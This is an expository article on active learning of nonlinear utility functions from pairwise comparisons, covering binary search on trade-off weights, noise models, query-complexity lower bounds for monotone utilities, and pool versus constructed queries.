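# Active learning of nonlinear utility functions from pairwise comparisons

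## What a pairwise comparison reveals about a utility function

Active learning of a utility function from pairwise comparisons is a method for finding out what a person values. A learner, usually a computer program, shows the person two options, records which one they prefer, and uses the answer to choose the next pair. It uses the answers to build a formula that gives a higher number to whichever option the person likes better. The formula can then score options the person hasn't compared.

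Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that an eye doctor can find a good lens prescription among millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions. A handful is enough because the doctor knows how prescriptions relate to one another. Without that knowledge, the doctor could infer almost nothing about one pair of lenses from the patient's answer about another.

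### Terms

An outcome is one of the things compared, for example a flat, a basket of goods or the results of a health policy. Its d attributes are the measured quantities that describe it, such as a flat's rent and commuting time. A utility function u assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of the attributes, but it assigns the same value to the tenth hundred euros as to the first, which few people do.

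A feature map φ loosens this restriction. It turns an outcome x into m numbers, called features, and the utility is often a weighted sum of them: u(x) = w·φ(x). One feature might be the square root of income, another the product of two attributes. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) use this set-up in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, with a feature map that the learner knows and non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fixing the sum loses no generality because, as Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged. A nonlinear utility is therefore one that is not a weighted sum of the original attributes, though it may well be a weighted sum of other features.

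In a comparison query, a person sees two options, x and y, and says which they prefer. (Some studies also allow the answer "about equal".) *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that when the utility is w·φ(x), the answer depends only on the sign of w·(φ(x) − φ(y)). Each question therefore splits the space of possible weights along a hyperplane, and the learner finds out from the answer which side the true weights are on. The version space is the set of weights, or more generally of utilities, that fit all the answers so far. Work closer to operations research, such as *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), calls this the "ambiguity set".

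An active learner chooses the pairs, whereas a passive learner receives them from a distribution it does not control. An active learner may be able to invent options (composed queries) or may have to choose them from a given list (pool queries). Zilberstein and colleagues use composed queries in which people compare hypothetical results of a transplant system, which may not be achievable under any actual policy. Composed queries let the learner cut the version space anywhere, provided it can find options with the required features and people can understand them. A pool avoids strange options but may not contain the most helpful pair.

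Query complexity is the number of comparison queries needed to reach accuracy ε. If the answers or the method are random, the probability of failing to reach that accuracy must be at most δ.

### Binary search on one trade-off weight

Suppose someone choosing a flat cares about rent and commuting. The first feature is the monthly saving on rent divided by €1,000, the second is the monthly saving in travel time divided by 40 hours, and the utility is w times the first plus (1 − w) times the second. The learner must estimate only w, which lies between 0 and 1.

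To test whether w exceeds some value t, the learner constructs two flats. Flat A saves only money, with features (1 − t, 0), and flat B saves only time, with features (0, t). Their utilities are w(1 − t) and (1 − w)t. The first minus the second is w − t, so the person picks A if w is above t and B if it is below.

Suppose the true weight w is 0.3. The first question sets t = 0.5 and offers €500 against 20 hours. The person takes the hours, so w is below 0.5. The second sets t = 0.25 and offers €750 against 10 hours. The person takes the money, so w is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each answer halves the interval, and seven answers narrow it to between 0.297 and 0.305, which is 1/128 of the original range.

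If the pairs instead arrive at random, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then after n answers w lies somewhere between the closest t below it and the closest t above it, a gap that averages about 2/n. Getting the gap under 1% takes around 200 questions instead of 7, and getting it under 0.1% takes around 2,000 instead of 10. This is the standard illustration of what active learning can gain. In general, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers to reach error ε, while an active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

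The method also works when the learner must choose from a fixed pool of pairs. Given 200 random pairs, the learner can sort them by their values of t and search the sorted list, which takes 8 answers and leaves the same gap as asking all 200. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) covers this pool version. Zhu notes, however, that savings this large mostly appear for fairly simple classes of functions and under favourable noise.

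### What the answers leave out

Let g be any strictly increasing function, for instance the square root. Then g(u(x)) is larger than g(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is larger than u(y). A person with utility u and a person with utility g(u) therefore answer every pairwise comparison of sure outcomes the same way, so we cannot distinguish u from g(u) using these comparisons alone.

When utility depends on a single attribute and more of it is always better, a learner gains nothing from pairwise comparisons. With money, €200 is preferred to €100 whether the utility is the amount, its square root or its square. The learner can predict every answer without asking, but it can't learn the utility's curvature, meaning how the value of an extra euro changes as the total grows.

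The invariance can also help the learner. Someone whose utility is the product of two positive attributes, x·y, answers exactly like someone whose utility is log x + log y, which is linear in the features log x and log y.

Comparisons can reveal the curvature of utility in one attribute once a second attribute provides a scale for measuring it. Suppose two people value x euros and y free hours a month, the first with utility √x + y and the second with x/10 + y. Both value the first €100 at 10 hours. If they choose between €400 with no free hours and €100 with 15 free hours, the first person compares 20 with 25 and takes the hours, while the second compares 40 with 25 and takes the money. This one answer distinguishes the curved utility from the straight one, but only if an hour is always worth the same. If the value of an additional hour also changes, the learner has to estimate both curves.

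Choices between lotteries can reveal the shape of a utility function using money alone. Suppose a person can either take €40 for certain or flip a coin for €100 or nothing. Someone who maximises the average amount compares 40 with 50 and flips the coin. Someone who maximises the average square root compares 6.3 with 5 and takes the €40. Lottery choices determine the utility function up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so the whole shape of the curve is recoverable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies this classical result to comparisons between courses of action.

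Inconsistent answers can also reveal the size of a utility difference. People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, and random utility models explain this by adding a random error to each utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring x to y is the logistic function of the utility difference, 1/(1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))). In the Thurstone model, the errors are Gaussian and the probability follows the cumulative normal curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves stay within 0.01 of each other, so data seldom give strong evidence for one over the other.

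Under Bradley-Terry, a utility difference of 0 gives a 50% choice frequency, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Suppose a viewer compares photographs at three levels of sharpness and picks level 2 over level 1 in 73% of trials, but level 3 over level 2 in only 62%. The first step then adds 1 to utility and the second adds 0.5, so the learner has found curvature in a single attribute without using lotteries. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can contain more information than error-free ones, but they add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times.

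That dependence is a weakness. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) considers two improvements to a chatbot's answer: correcting an obvious spelling mistake, and replacing dangerous medical advice with sound advice. People prefer each improved version nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same value. Part of the problem is that the curve relating utility difference to choice frequency is almost flat near 100%. A frequency of 99% means a utility difference of 4.6, and 99.9% means 6.9. Telling those apart would take hundreds of repeated comparisons, but real datasets usually contain each pair once.

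Whitfill and Slocum also collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much money an improvement was worth. The amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weaker than the spelling example because Bradley-Terry describes how repeated answers to one pair vary, not how values vary across different pairs.

### Four goals

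"Learning preferences" can refer to at least four goals, and a query count proved for one does not carry over to the others.

Recovering the weights means estimating w to within ε of the truth. A learner needs this when the options are not yet known, for instance when somebody will later use the utility to design a policy. Predicting unseen comparisons means getting the answer wrong on at most a fraction ε of new pairs drawn from a given distribution. Ge and colleagues show that a learner can predict perfectly while learning nothing about the weights. If one option in every pair is better on all features, any non-negative weights predict every answer correctly, so the prediction error is zero from the start. But because the answers are the same whatever w is, even an unlimited number of them would not narrow the weights down.

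Ranking a finite list is a different task because only the order matters. Putting 100 unrelated items in order takes at least 525 yes/no answers, since there are 100! possible orders and each answer supplies at most one bit. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the items have known positions in a d-dimensional space and that the person prefers whatever is closer to some ideal point. In two dimensions, this leaves only about 12 million possible orders of 100 items and lowers the minimum to 24 answers. Their algorithm skips any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones, and on average it needs a number of questions proportional to d log n to rank n items. Even under this assumption, a learner that drew pairs at random would have to ask about nearly all 4,950 pairs of the 100 items.

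Finding the best option takes fewer comparisons than ranking all of them. With error-free answers, 14 comparisons find the best of 15 options, because every other option has to lose once, whereas sorting all 15 takes at least 41. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, start from a common decision-making procedure that compares all 105 pairs, and argue that comparisons among clearly inferior options are mostly wasted effort. Their method re-ranks the options after each answer, then compares the top option with the highest-ranked one it has not yet been compared with. The answers are ratios, such as "three times as good", which give more information than a yes or no. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the related goal of picking the best k items, either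 exactly or to within a tolerance, from noisy yes/no answers.

### Why near-ties are costly

In both noise models, the answer approaches a coin toss as the two utilities approach each other. A learner that repeats a question and takes the majority answer needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/(p − 1/2)², where p is the chance that the person names the option they truly prefer. Under Bradley-Terry, p is 0.73 for a utility difference of 1 and 0.525 for a difference of 0.1, so the smaller difference requires about 86 times as many repeats.

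Binary search leads to pairs with nearly equal utilities. In the example of the flats, the utility difference was w − t, and the search moves t towards w. Suppose the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with those utilities multiplied by 10. The person then answers the first question correctly 88% of the time and the seventh 51% of the time. Ge and colleagues stop the search in a direction if the planned repeats of a question produce no clear majority, because the true weights must then lie close to the cut.

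Choosing the questions still reduces the number of answers needed when the answers are noisy. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) analyses a one-dimensional threshold with logistic noise, where the aim is to predict the answer probabilities to within ε. The active learner needs a number of answers that grows as a power of log(1/ε), while every passive learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε². Passive learners need more because most random questions land far from the threshold, where the candidate utilities predict nearly the same answers.

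A near-tie can be the best question to ask, depending on the goal. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown quantity. For a utility difference under the Bradley-Terry model, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given option, and is largest at p = 0.5. A hundred answers give the difference to within roughly 0.2 if the pair is evenly balanced, but only to within about 1 if one option is chosen 99% of the time. An error of 0.2 may be small enough for estimating weights, but it is too large to tell which of two options is ahead by 0.1. The options must also differ in their features, since comparing a flat with itself gives even odds but no information.

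Finding an exact ranking requires ordering even the close pairs. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is the sum over the items of 1/gap², where an item's gap is how far the choice frequency between it and its closest neighbour in the order is from 50%. A pair of neighbours at 51% needs about 625 times as many comparisons as a pair at 75%, so a few close pairs can account for most of the comparisons.

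A learner that only has to find a good option can leave pairs of nearly equal options unsettled, because choosing the worse one loses very little. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore use a stopping rule that ends the questioning once a loss of more than 5% is unlikely. In simulations that allowed at most 2n further questions for n options, the rule avoided between 11% and 36% of those questions. Of the runs that it stopped, at most 9.5% ended with a loss of more than 5%, against a target of 10%.

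## How many questions arbitrary monotone utilities require

Seven answers were enough for the rent and commuting example because a single unknown number determined every preference. A much weaker assumption is that the utility is monotone, meaning that an outcome with at least as much of every attribute as another has at least as high a utility. (Attributes that people want less of, such as rent, count with the sign reversed.) Most people would accept this about their own preferences, and it makes some questions unnecessary, such as whether a flat that is cheaper, closer and larger than another is at least as good. But with twenty attributes, a learner that assumes only monotonicity may still need more than 180,000 comparisons to find the best option on a list.

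### The counting bound

A learner that asks k yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^k different sequences of answers, so it needs at least log₂ N questions to tell N utilities apart. This gives the earlier minimum of 525 answers for ranking 100 unrelated items. The bound holds however the learner picks its questions. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that, for yes/no functions, letting the learner randomise and fail a quarter of the time lowers the minimum by only one question. If people may also answer "about equal", k answers can separate up to 3^k utilities, which divides the minimum by about 1.58.

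There are infinitely many linear utilities, so the learner can only aim to separate those that differ noticeably. A packing argument starts with a set of weight vectors in which any two disagree by more than 2ε about the utility of some outcome. No estimate can be within ε of two of these vectors, so the learner must return a different estimate for each. Zilberstein and colleagues show that with d attributes such a set can hold on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, since weights that sum to 1 fill a region of d − 1 dimensions. Each comparison gives a yes-or-no answer, so the minimum number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the set's size, which is of order d log(1/ε). With ten attributes, halving the error multiplies the number of vectors by 2⁹ and adds nine comparisons to the minimum.

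For monotone utilities, the same argument gives a far larger minimum number of answers. Gao and Wellner (2008), in *Entropy Estimate For High Dimensional Monotonic Functions*, consider monotone functions of d attributes, with attributes and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They cut the space of outcomes into (1/ε)^d small cubes and give each cube a base value that rises in steps with its attributes. They then raise or lower each cube's value by half a step. The function stays monotone whichever cubes they raise, so there are 2 to the power (1/ε)^d such functions. Many of these functions differ from one another by an average of order ε, and comparisons can detect the differences because, among cubes with the same base value, the person prefers the raised ones. The minimum number of answers is therefore of order (1/ε)^d. With ten attributes, halving the error multiplies this minimum by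 1,024.

The effect is visible even when each attribute is simply present or absent, so that d attributes make 2^d outcomes. Brouwer and Christensen (2017), in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*, computed how many complete rankings of these outcomes never place an outcome above one that has all the same attributes and more. For three attributes, 48 of the 40,320 possible rankings qualify. The logarithms of their counts give these minimum numbers of yes-or-no answers for learning the whole ranking:

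| Attributes | Outcomes | No assumption | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 | 118 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 296 | 177 |
| 7 | 128 | 717 | 458 |

Monotonicity removes more than 60% of the minimum for three attributes but only 36% for seven.

### Outcomes that do not dominate one another

Finding only the best option can be as impractical as learning the whole ranking. Suppose flats can have ten extras, such as a balcony, a lift or a parking space, and a list contains one flat for each of the 252 combinations of exactly five. Any two of these flats have different sets of five extras, so each has an extra the other lacks. Monotonicity therefore doesn't rank any pair.

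A monotone utility can rank the 252 flats in any order, for example by placing all flats with fewer than five extras below them and all flats with more than five above them. As in the earlier search among 15 options, every flat except the best has to lose at least one comparison, so the learner needs 251 comparisons. With twenty extras and ten per flat, the list has 184,756 flats and the learner needs 184,755 comparisons, which take more than 500 hours at ten seconds each. Asking about invented flats with more or fewer extras doesn't help, because under the utilities described above, the answers are the same for every order of the list.

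A cruder utility, which only separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, also takes many questions to learn. Any selection of flats from the list could be the acceptable ones, so with d extras there are at least 2^N monotone yes/no functions, where N is the length of the list. *Asymptotic enumeration via graph containers and entropy* (2025) gives this as the simplest lower bound for a counting problem that Dedekind posed in 1897. With eight extras, learning the function therefore requires at least 70 answers. Using the exact number of functions, about 5.6 × 10²², raises that minimum only to 76, so the flats with half the extras account for nearly all of it.

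If the utility is a weighted sum of the extras, the best flat on the same list is easy to find. The learner compares two flats that differ in one swap, for example a balcony in place of a lift, to learn which extra has the larger weight. Sorting twenty extras this way takes at most 69 comparisons, and the best flat is the one with the top ten. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for any list of combinations of n attributes, about n² comparisons (up to logarithmic factors) are enough to find the best entry under a linear utility. Choosing these comparisons may still take exponential computing time.

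Tolerating some risk or some loss doesn't necessarily make arbitrary monotone utilities learnable with few comparisons. Suppose one combination of ten extras is worth 1 and all the others on the list are worth 0, while every flat with more than ten extras is worth 1 and every flat with fewer is worth 0. Choosing any flat from the list except the right one loses the full value. Until a comparison includes the right flat, the learner sees only ties between flats on the list. Since 10,000 comparisons can cover at most 20,000 of the 184,756 flats, the learner has at most an 11% chance of finding the right one if its position is random.

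Predicting most outcomes correctly is easier, but still takes many questions. *Learning circuits with few negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2014) studies a learner that may ask for the value of a monotone yes/no function at any outcome, and may be wrong on a fraction ε of all 2^d outcomes. The paper proves that, for a wide range of ε, this learner needs a number of questions exponential in √d/ε. Comparisons could at best halve this number, since comparing two outcomes reveals no more than asking for both values. An older method learns from random examples, and its exponent is within a logarithmic factor of this one. So choosing the questions helps much less here than it did in the search for a single threshold.

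### Two people with monotone utilities

The figure of 184,755 depends on the form of the questions. If the person knew the whole list and could name the best flat, 18 bits would be enough to identify it. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any form of question, but it requires a second person.

The result concerns outcomes on the positive part of the unit sphere, where no attribute is negative and the squares of the attributes sum to 1. Two people have monotone utilities u₁ and u₂ that take only the values 0 and 1. For every even d, any protocol that finds an exact maximiser of u₁ + u₂ with probability at least 2/3 for every such pair of utilities needs 2^Ω(d) bits of communication in the worst case, meaning that the number of bits grows at least as fast as 2^(cd) for some fixed positive c.

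The proof represents each half-combination as a point on the sphere where the chosen d/2 attributes are equal and the rest are zero. With four attributes, for example, one of the six points is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Each person has a private set of these points and assigns utility 1 to an outcome if it has at least as much of every attribute as some point in their set. This rule is monotone, but on the sphere it gives utility 1 only to the points in the set, because increasing any attribute of a point while keeping the others fixed would make the squares sum to more than 1.

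The total utility therefore reaches 2 only at a point in both people's sets. Once they have found a maximiser, the two people need only one more bit of communication to decide whether their sets share a point. This is the set disjointness problem, a standard hard case in communication complexity. Solving it takes a number of bits proportional to the number of points the sets are chosen from, even for randomised protocols that may fail a third of the time. Here those points are the half-combinations, whose number grows exponentially with d.

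Zilberstein and colleagues convert the number of bits into a number of comparisons. An answer of "first", "second" or "about equal" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The learner's questions add no information about the two people, because the learner chooses each question using only the earlier answers. A task that requires B bits therefore requires at least B/1.58 comparisons, so the number of comparisons, like the number of bits, is exponential in d.

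The proposition does not cover a single person, so the flat example is the relevant argument there. It is also a worst-case result, built from utilities that jump from 0 to 1 at isolated points, and real preferences may be much easier to learn. The proof also covers some approximate maximisation. When the two sets overlap, the maximum is 2, so any protocol that guarantees more than half the maximum must find a shared point, and the same proof rules it out. For auctions of bundles of goods, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes an older result that even a weak approximation needs exponential communication.

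Zilberstein and colleagues use the proposition to justify assuming linear utilities in their transplant study. The proposition is a good reason to assume some structure beyond monotonicity, but not to prefer linear utilities over other structured ones.

### Assumptions that make the problem manageable

One option is to assume that the utility depends on a limited number of features. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, an unrestricted utility has 2²⁰, or about a million, values. If only single attributes and pairs of attributes matter, 20 + 190 = 210 weights describe it. The utility is then linear in 210 known features, and the packing minimum grows in proportion to the number of features instead of exponentially in the number of attributes.

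Limiting which attributes interact also makes the questions simpler. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) treats utilities that are sums of terms, each involving a small group of attributes. The learner can ask about one group at a time while the attributes that interact with it stay at fixed reference levels, so the person doesn't have to think about every attribute at once.

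A yes/no utility can take few questions to learn when only a few minimal combinations of extras make a flat acceptable. Suppose there are twenty possible extras, and a flat is acceptable if, and only if, it has all of a particular ten. The learner starts with a flat that has all twenty and removes one extra at a time, comparing the result with the full flat. If the person finds them equal, the extra stays out, and otherwise the learner puts it back. Twenty questions identify the set. The earlier case of the single valuable flat was much harder because every flat with more than ten extras was also worth 1, so removing extras gave no information until only ten were left. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the general result that a learner with both random examples and questions of its own choosing can learn a monotone function with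 s minimal acceptable combinations in time polynomial in s and the number of attributes.

Assumptions about the shape of the utility can also reduce the number of questions. Suppose people rank 1,000 possible budgets for a project. Without such assumptions, learning one person's ranking takes at least 8,530 yes-or-no answers. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) assumes that each person has a favourite budget and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. The learner can find the favourite by binary search on neighbouring budgets and then merge the two sides into one ranking, which takes about 1,000 comparisons. If preference depends only on the distance in euros from an ideal amount, each answer shows which side of the midpoint between two budgets the ideal lies on. There are fewer than 500,000 midpoints, so binary search over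 them takes 19 comparisons. With several attributes, assuming smoothness also helps because it rules out sudden jumps, so an answer about one outcome gives information about its neighbours. The number of questions can still grow quickly with the number of attributes.

A learner can also settle for any flat in the top 1% of the 184,756. If it draws 299 flats at random, at least one of them is in the top 1% with probability 95%, and it can find the best of them with 298 comparisons. The same number of draws would be enough for a list a thousand times longer, and the method doesn't assume monotonicity. The guarantee covers only the chosen flat's rank, not its value, so if a single flat is worth far more than all the others, the learner will probably miss it.

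## Utilities that are linear in known features

The usual way to make a nonlinear utility learnable is to fix the feature map φ in advance and learn only the m weights in u(x) = w·φ(x). φ contains any curvature, such as the logarithm of income, and any interaction, such as the product of two attributes, so each answer still cuts the space of weights along a hyperplane. The number of questions depends on m, not on how many outcomes the weights will later score.

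### Learning from pairs that arrive at random

Ge and colleagues start with a passive learner. If people answer without error, it can learn to predict unseen comparisons from on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε pairs, whatever distribution the pairs come from. This follows from the theory of linear classifiers, because each answer is the sign of w·(φ(x) − φ(y)).

It may be impossible to learn the weights themselves, as with the earlier pairs in which one option is better on every feature. The proof uses two people who each care about only one feature, but not the same one. Their weight vectors are √2 apart, yet they answer every such pair the same way, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of the vectors.

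Noise makes prediction harder but can make the weights easier to find. Ge and colleagues show that the number of pairs needed for prediction can grow exponentially in 1/ε if nearly all the pairs the learner receives are close to ties. But if the learner knows the noise curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model, it can infer from choice frequencies how much better one option is, so even the one-sided pairs help. The error in the weights after n answers is then of order √((m + log(1/δ))/n), provided the pairs vary enough in every direction of feature space.

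### Bisection along each axis

An active learner can avoid uninformative pairs. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, they lie in a region of m − 1 dimensions. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues lays m − 1 perpendicular axes through this region and runs a binary search along each. At each step, it takes the hyperplane that halves the remaining width and shows the person two options whose features differ by a vector perpendicular to that hyperplane. The learner can infer from the answer which half contains w.

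The search along an axis ends when the width is at most 2ε/√(m − 1). The weights then lie in a box with sides of at most that length, and every point of the box is within ε of its centre. The procedure takes about (m − 1) log₂(√(m − 1)/(2ε)) questions, which is of order m log(√m/ε). With ten features, that is about 35 questions for an error of 0.1 and 65 for an error of 0.01. The packing minimum of Zilberstein and colleagues is of order m log(1/ε), so there is little room for improvement. If the options match v closely but not exactly, each answer still removes at least two fifths of the width.

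When answers are noisy, the algorithm asks each question T times and follows the majority if it is clear. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct answer when w lies ε/√(m − 1) from the cut. The theorem states a total of order log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)² answers, which can't be right because that is roughly the number of repeats for a single cut. The proof multiplies the repeats by the number of cuts, m log(√m/ε), but this factor is missing from its final line and from Ge and colleagues' slides on the paper.

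The paper's corollary for the Bradley-Terry model also understates the repeats needed per cut. It gives √m/ε, but p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√m) in this model, so the repeats grow like m/ε². With both corrections, the total is of order m²/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is still polynomial, so the paper's main claim holds. However, the active bound is not much better than the passive one, as the paper claims, because the passive bound above is about m/ε² when the pairs are well spread.

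The constants are also large. With ten features, ε = 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and utilities between 0 and 1, the proof's formula gives about 380,000 repeats of each of the 35 questions, or some 13 million answers. This is partly because, under Bradley-Terry, a person with utilities on that scale picks the best possible outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. Multiplying the utilities by 10 cuts the repeats a hundredfold, which still leaves thousands per question. Majority voting is wasteful because it reduces these thousands of answers to one bit and discards how often the person chose each option. The large numbers are therefore not an argument against choosing questions when answers are noisy.

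### Features that cannot vary separately

The bisection assumes that the learner can find two options whose features differ by whatever v the search requires. Ge and colleagues fix one option at x = 0 and look for an x′ with φ(x′) = φ(0) + v, so they need to invert φ. They treat this mainly as a matter of computing time and name it as an open difficulty in their conclusion, but in many cases no such x′ exists.

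Inversion is easy if each feature depends on a different single attribute, as with log x₁ and log x₂. It fails when there are more features than attributes, as there usually are once someone adds squares and products. With the features x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, for example, outcomes have only two attributes, so they form a curved surface in a three-dimensional feature space, and most points in that space correspond to no outcome. No two options can differ only in the product, because options with the same x₁ and x₂ also have the same product.

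The learner can avoid this problem by comparing two ties. Suppose a job offer includes x₁ months of extra leave and a bonus of x₂ thousand euros, and the person's utility is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂. The x₁x₂ term is included because leave is worth more to someone with money to spend on it.

The learner first offers the person a choice between 0.3 months (nine days) of leave with no bonus, (0.3, 0), and a bonus with no leave, (0, b), and bisects b until the person is indifferent. The utilities are 0.15 and 0.3b, so the person is indifferent at b = 0.5, or €500. The learner then adds €1,000 to both options and searches again, comparing (0.3, 1) with (0, 1 + b). The option with leave now has utility 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.51 and the other has 0.3(1 + b), so the person is indifferent at b = 0.7.

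The learner doesn't know the weights, but each tie gives it an equation:

- 0.3w₁ = 0.5w₂
- 0.3w₁ + w₂ + 0.3w₃ = 1.7w₂

The first equation gives w₁ = (5/3)w₂, and substituting this into the second gives w₃ = (2/3)w₂. The weights sum to 1, so w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and w₃ = 0.2. The product accounts for the entire €200 rise in the price of nine days' leave.

If each search starts with b between 0 and 1, seven answers locate each tie to within 0.004, so 14 answers give all three weights to within 0.01. (The first tie happens to be at b = 0.5, the first value tried, so that search takes only one question if the person can say "about equal".) The general bound for three features and the same error is about 12 answers, so being unable to invert φ adds only about two questions here.

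In general, the learner needs m − 1 ties whose feature differences are linearly independent. Pairs with this property exist unless some weighted sum of the features is the same for every outcome, in which case the weights are not unique anyway. The tied options must also be ones that the learner can offer.

The distance between the questions also affects the precision of w₃. If the learner had added only €100 to both options, the second tie would have come at b = 0.52. The product would then have changed b by 0.02 instead of 0.2, so the same error in b would produce ten times the error in w₃. Three or four more halvings of each interval make up for this if the answers are error-free, but a tenfold gain in precision can take a hundred times as many repeats if they are noisy.

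### Ranking by distance from an ideal point

Some utilities that look nonlinear are linear in suitable features. The ideal-point model of Jamieson and Nowak is an example. If r is the unknown ideal point and x is an item's known position, one utility that fits the model is minus the squared distance between them, which expands to 2r·x − ‖x‖² − ‖r‖². The last term is the same for every item, so it drops out of comparisons. The rest is a weighted sum of d + 1 features: the d coordinates of x and its squared length, whose weight is already known to be −1. Each answer shows which side of the plane halfway between the two items the ideal point is on.

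The planes for all pairs of n items divide the space into cells, and every point in a cell ranks the items in the same order. There are about n^(2d)/(2^d d!) cells, far fewer than the n! orders of unrelated items. For 1,000 items the minimum numbers of answers are:

| What the learner knows | Minimum answers |
|---|---|
| Positions in 2 dimensions | 37 |
| Positions in 10 dimensions | 168 |
| Nothing (log₂ 1000!) | 8,530 |

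The algorithm comes close to these minimums on average. It adds the items in random order and has to ask about a pair only when the plane between the two items crosses the cell that contains the ideal point. After k items, the chance that a given plane crosses this cell is at most of order d/k². A new item has k possible comparisons, so it needs on the order of d/k questions, which sums to order d log n over all n items. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of questions.

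People often repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, so a majority vote over repeated answers does not reliably correct it. Jamieson and Nowak instead infer the order of two items i and j from comparisons with other items. If item k lies between i and j in the ranking, comparing i with k and k with j also reveals the order of i and j, and the learner can take a majority vote over many such k.

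Features also help with other kinds of question. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a complete ranking of n items and is then shown one pair it ordered wrongly. For arbitrary rankings, the learner needs on the order of n log n rounds. If the ranking comes from a weighted sum of d features, on the order of d² log n rounds are enough, even in the worst case.

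### Inventing pairs or choosing them from a pool

Jamieson and Nowak's figure of d log n questions is only an average. They show that, even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the items force a learner to ask at least n − 1 questions. This happens because the learner may only compare items on the list, and recent theory measures the effect of that restriction.

An example with three features shows the problem. A pool contains 100 pairs, one for each t = 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. In each pair, option A is worse than option B by t on feature 1, but better by t² on feature 2 and by 1 on feature 3. If a person's weights on the three features are in the proportions 2s : 1 : s², where s is one of the same 100 values, then A's advantage is proportional to t² − 2st + s², or (t − s)². This is zero for the pair with t = s and positive for the other 99. If the third weight is very slightly lower, the person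 prefers B in that pair and A in the other 99.

There are 100 such people, one for each s, and their weights range from nearly (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). From each pair in the pool, the learner can find out only whether the person is one particular member of this group, so in the worst case it has to ask about almost every pair. A learner that can construct its own pairs can offer a choice between one unit of feature 1 and 2c units of feature 2. The person takes feature 1 exactly when s is above c, so binary search over c finds s in seven questions.

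*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the general rates for linear classifiers in the plane. These correspond to comparisons with three features, one of which differs by the same amount in every pair. Pool queries need on the order of 1/ε answers in the worst case and composed queries on the order of log(1/ε). The advantage of composed queries depends on the linear structure. If an outcome is acceptable only when a single attribute falls within an unknown and possibly very narrow interval, composed queries don't achieve the logarithmic rate either, because answers about outcomes outside the interval don't indicate where it is.

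Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that the worst case for the pool learner persists even if the learner knows the direction of the weight vector to within an arbitrarily small angle. Knowing that the direction is one of D listed possibilities, such as D customer types, does help. The learner can then work out which of n offers a person would accept, even if the threshold for acceptance is unknown, from on the order of D + log n answers about those offers.

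Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, asks when a pool is as good as free choice, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. This is exactly the form that comparisons take, with φ(x) − φ(y) as the point to classify. Composed queries need about m log(1/ε) answers under every distribution, up to factors of log m. Pool queries match this if the pairs meet two conditions:

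- No hyperplane through the origin contains the feature differences of a positive fraction of pairs. In other words, no choice of weights makes a positive fraction of pairs exact ties.
- Every small range of directions, or its mirror image, has some chance of containing a pair's feature difference. (The mirror image counts because swapping the two options reverses the difference.)

If either condition fails, the pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers for some distributions, even with an unlimited pool. The 100 pairs above violate the second condition because they all lie along one curve.

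The pool must also be large enough, and the required size can't be known in advance. For three or more features and any pool size fixed beforehand, Sharma constructs a distribution that meets both conditions but still requires on the order of 1/ε answers, because informative pairs are so rare that the pool almost certainly contains none. Even when the directions are evenly spread, the number of pairs Sharma's method inspects grows exponentially with m, although a person has to answer only a few of them.

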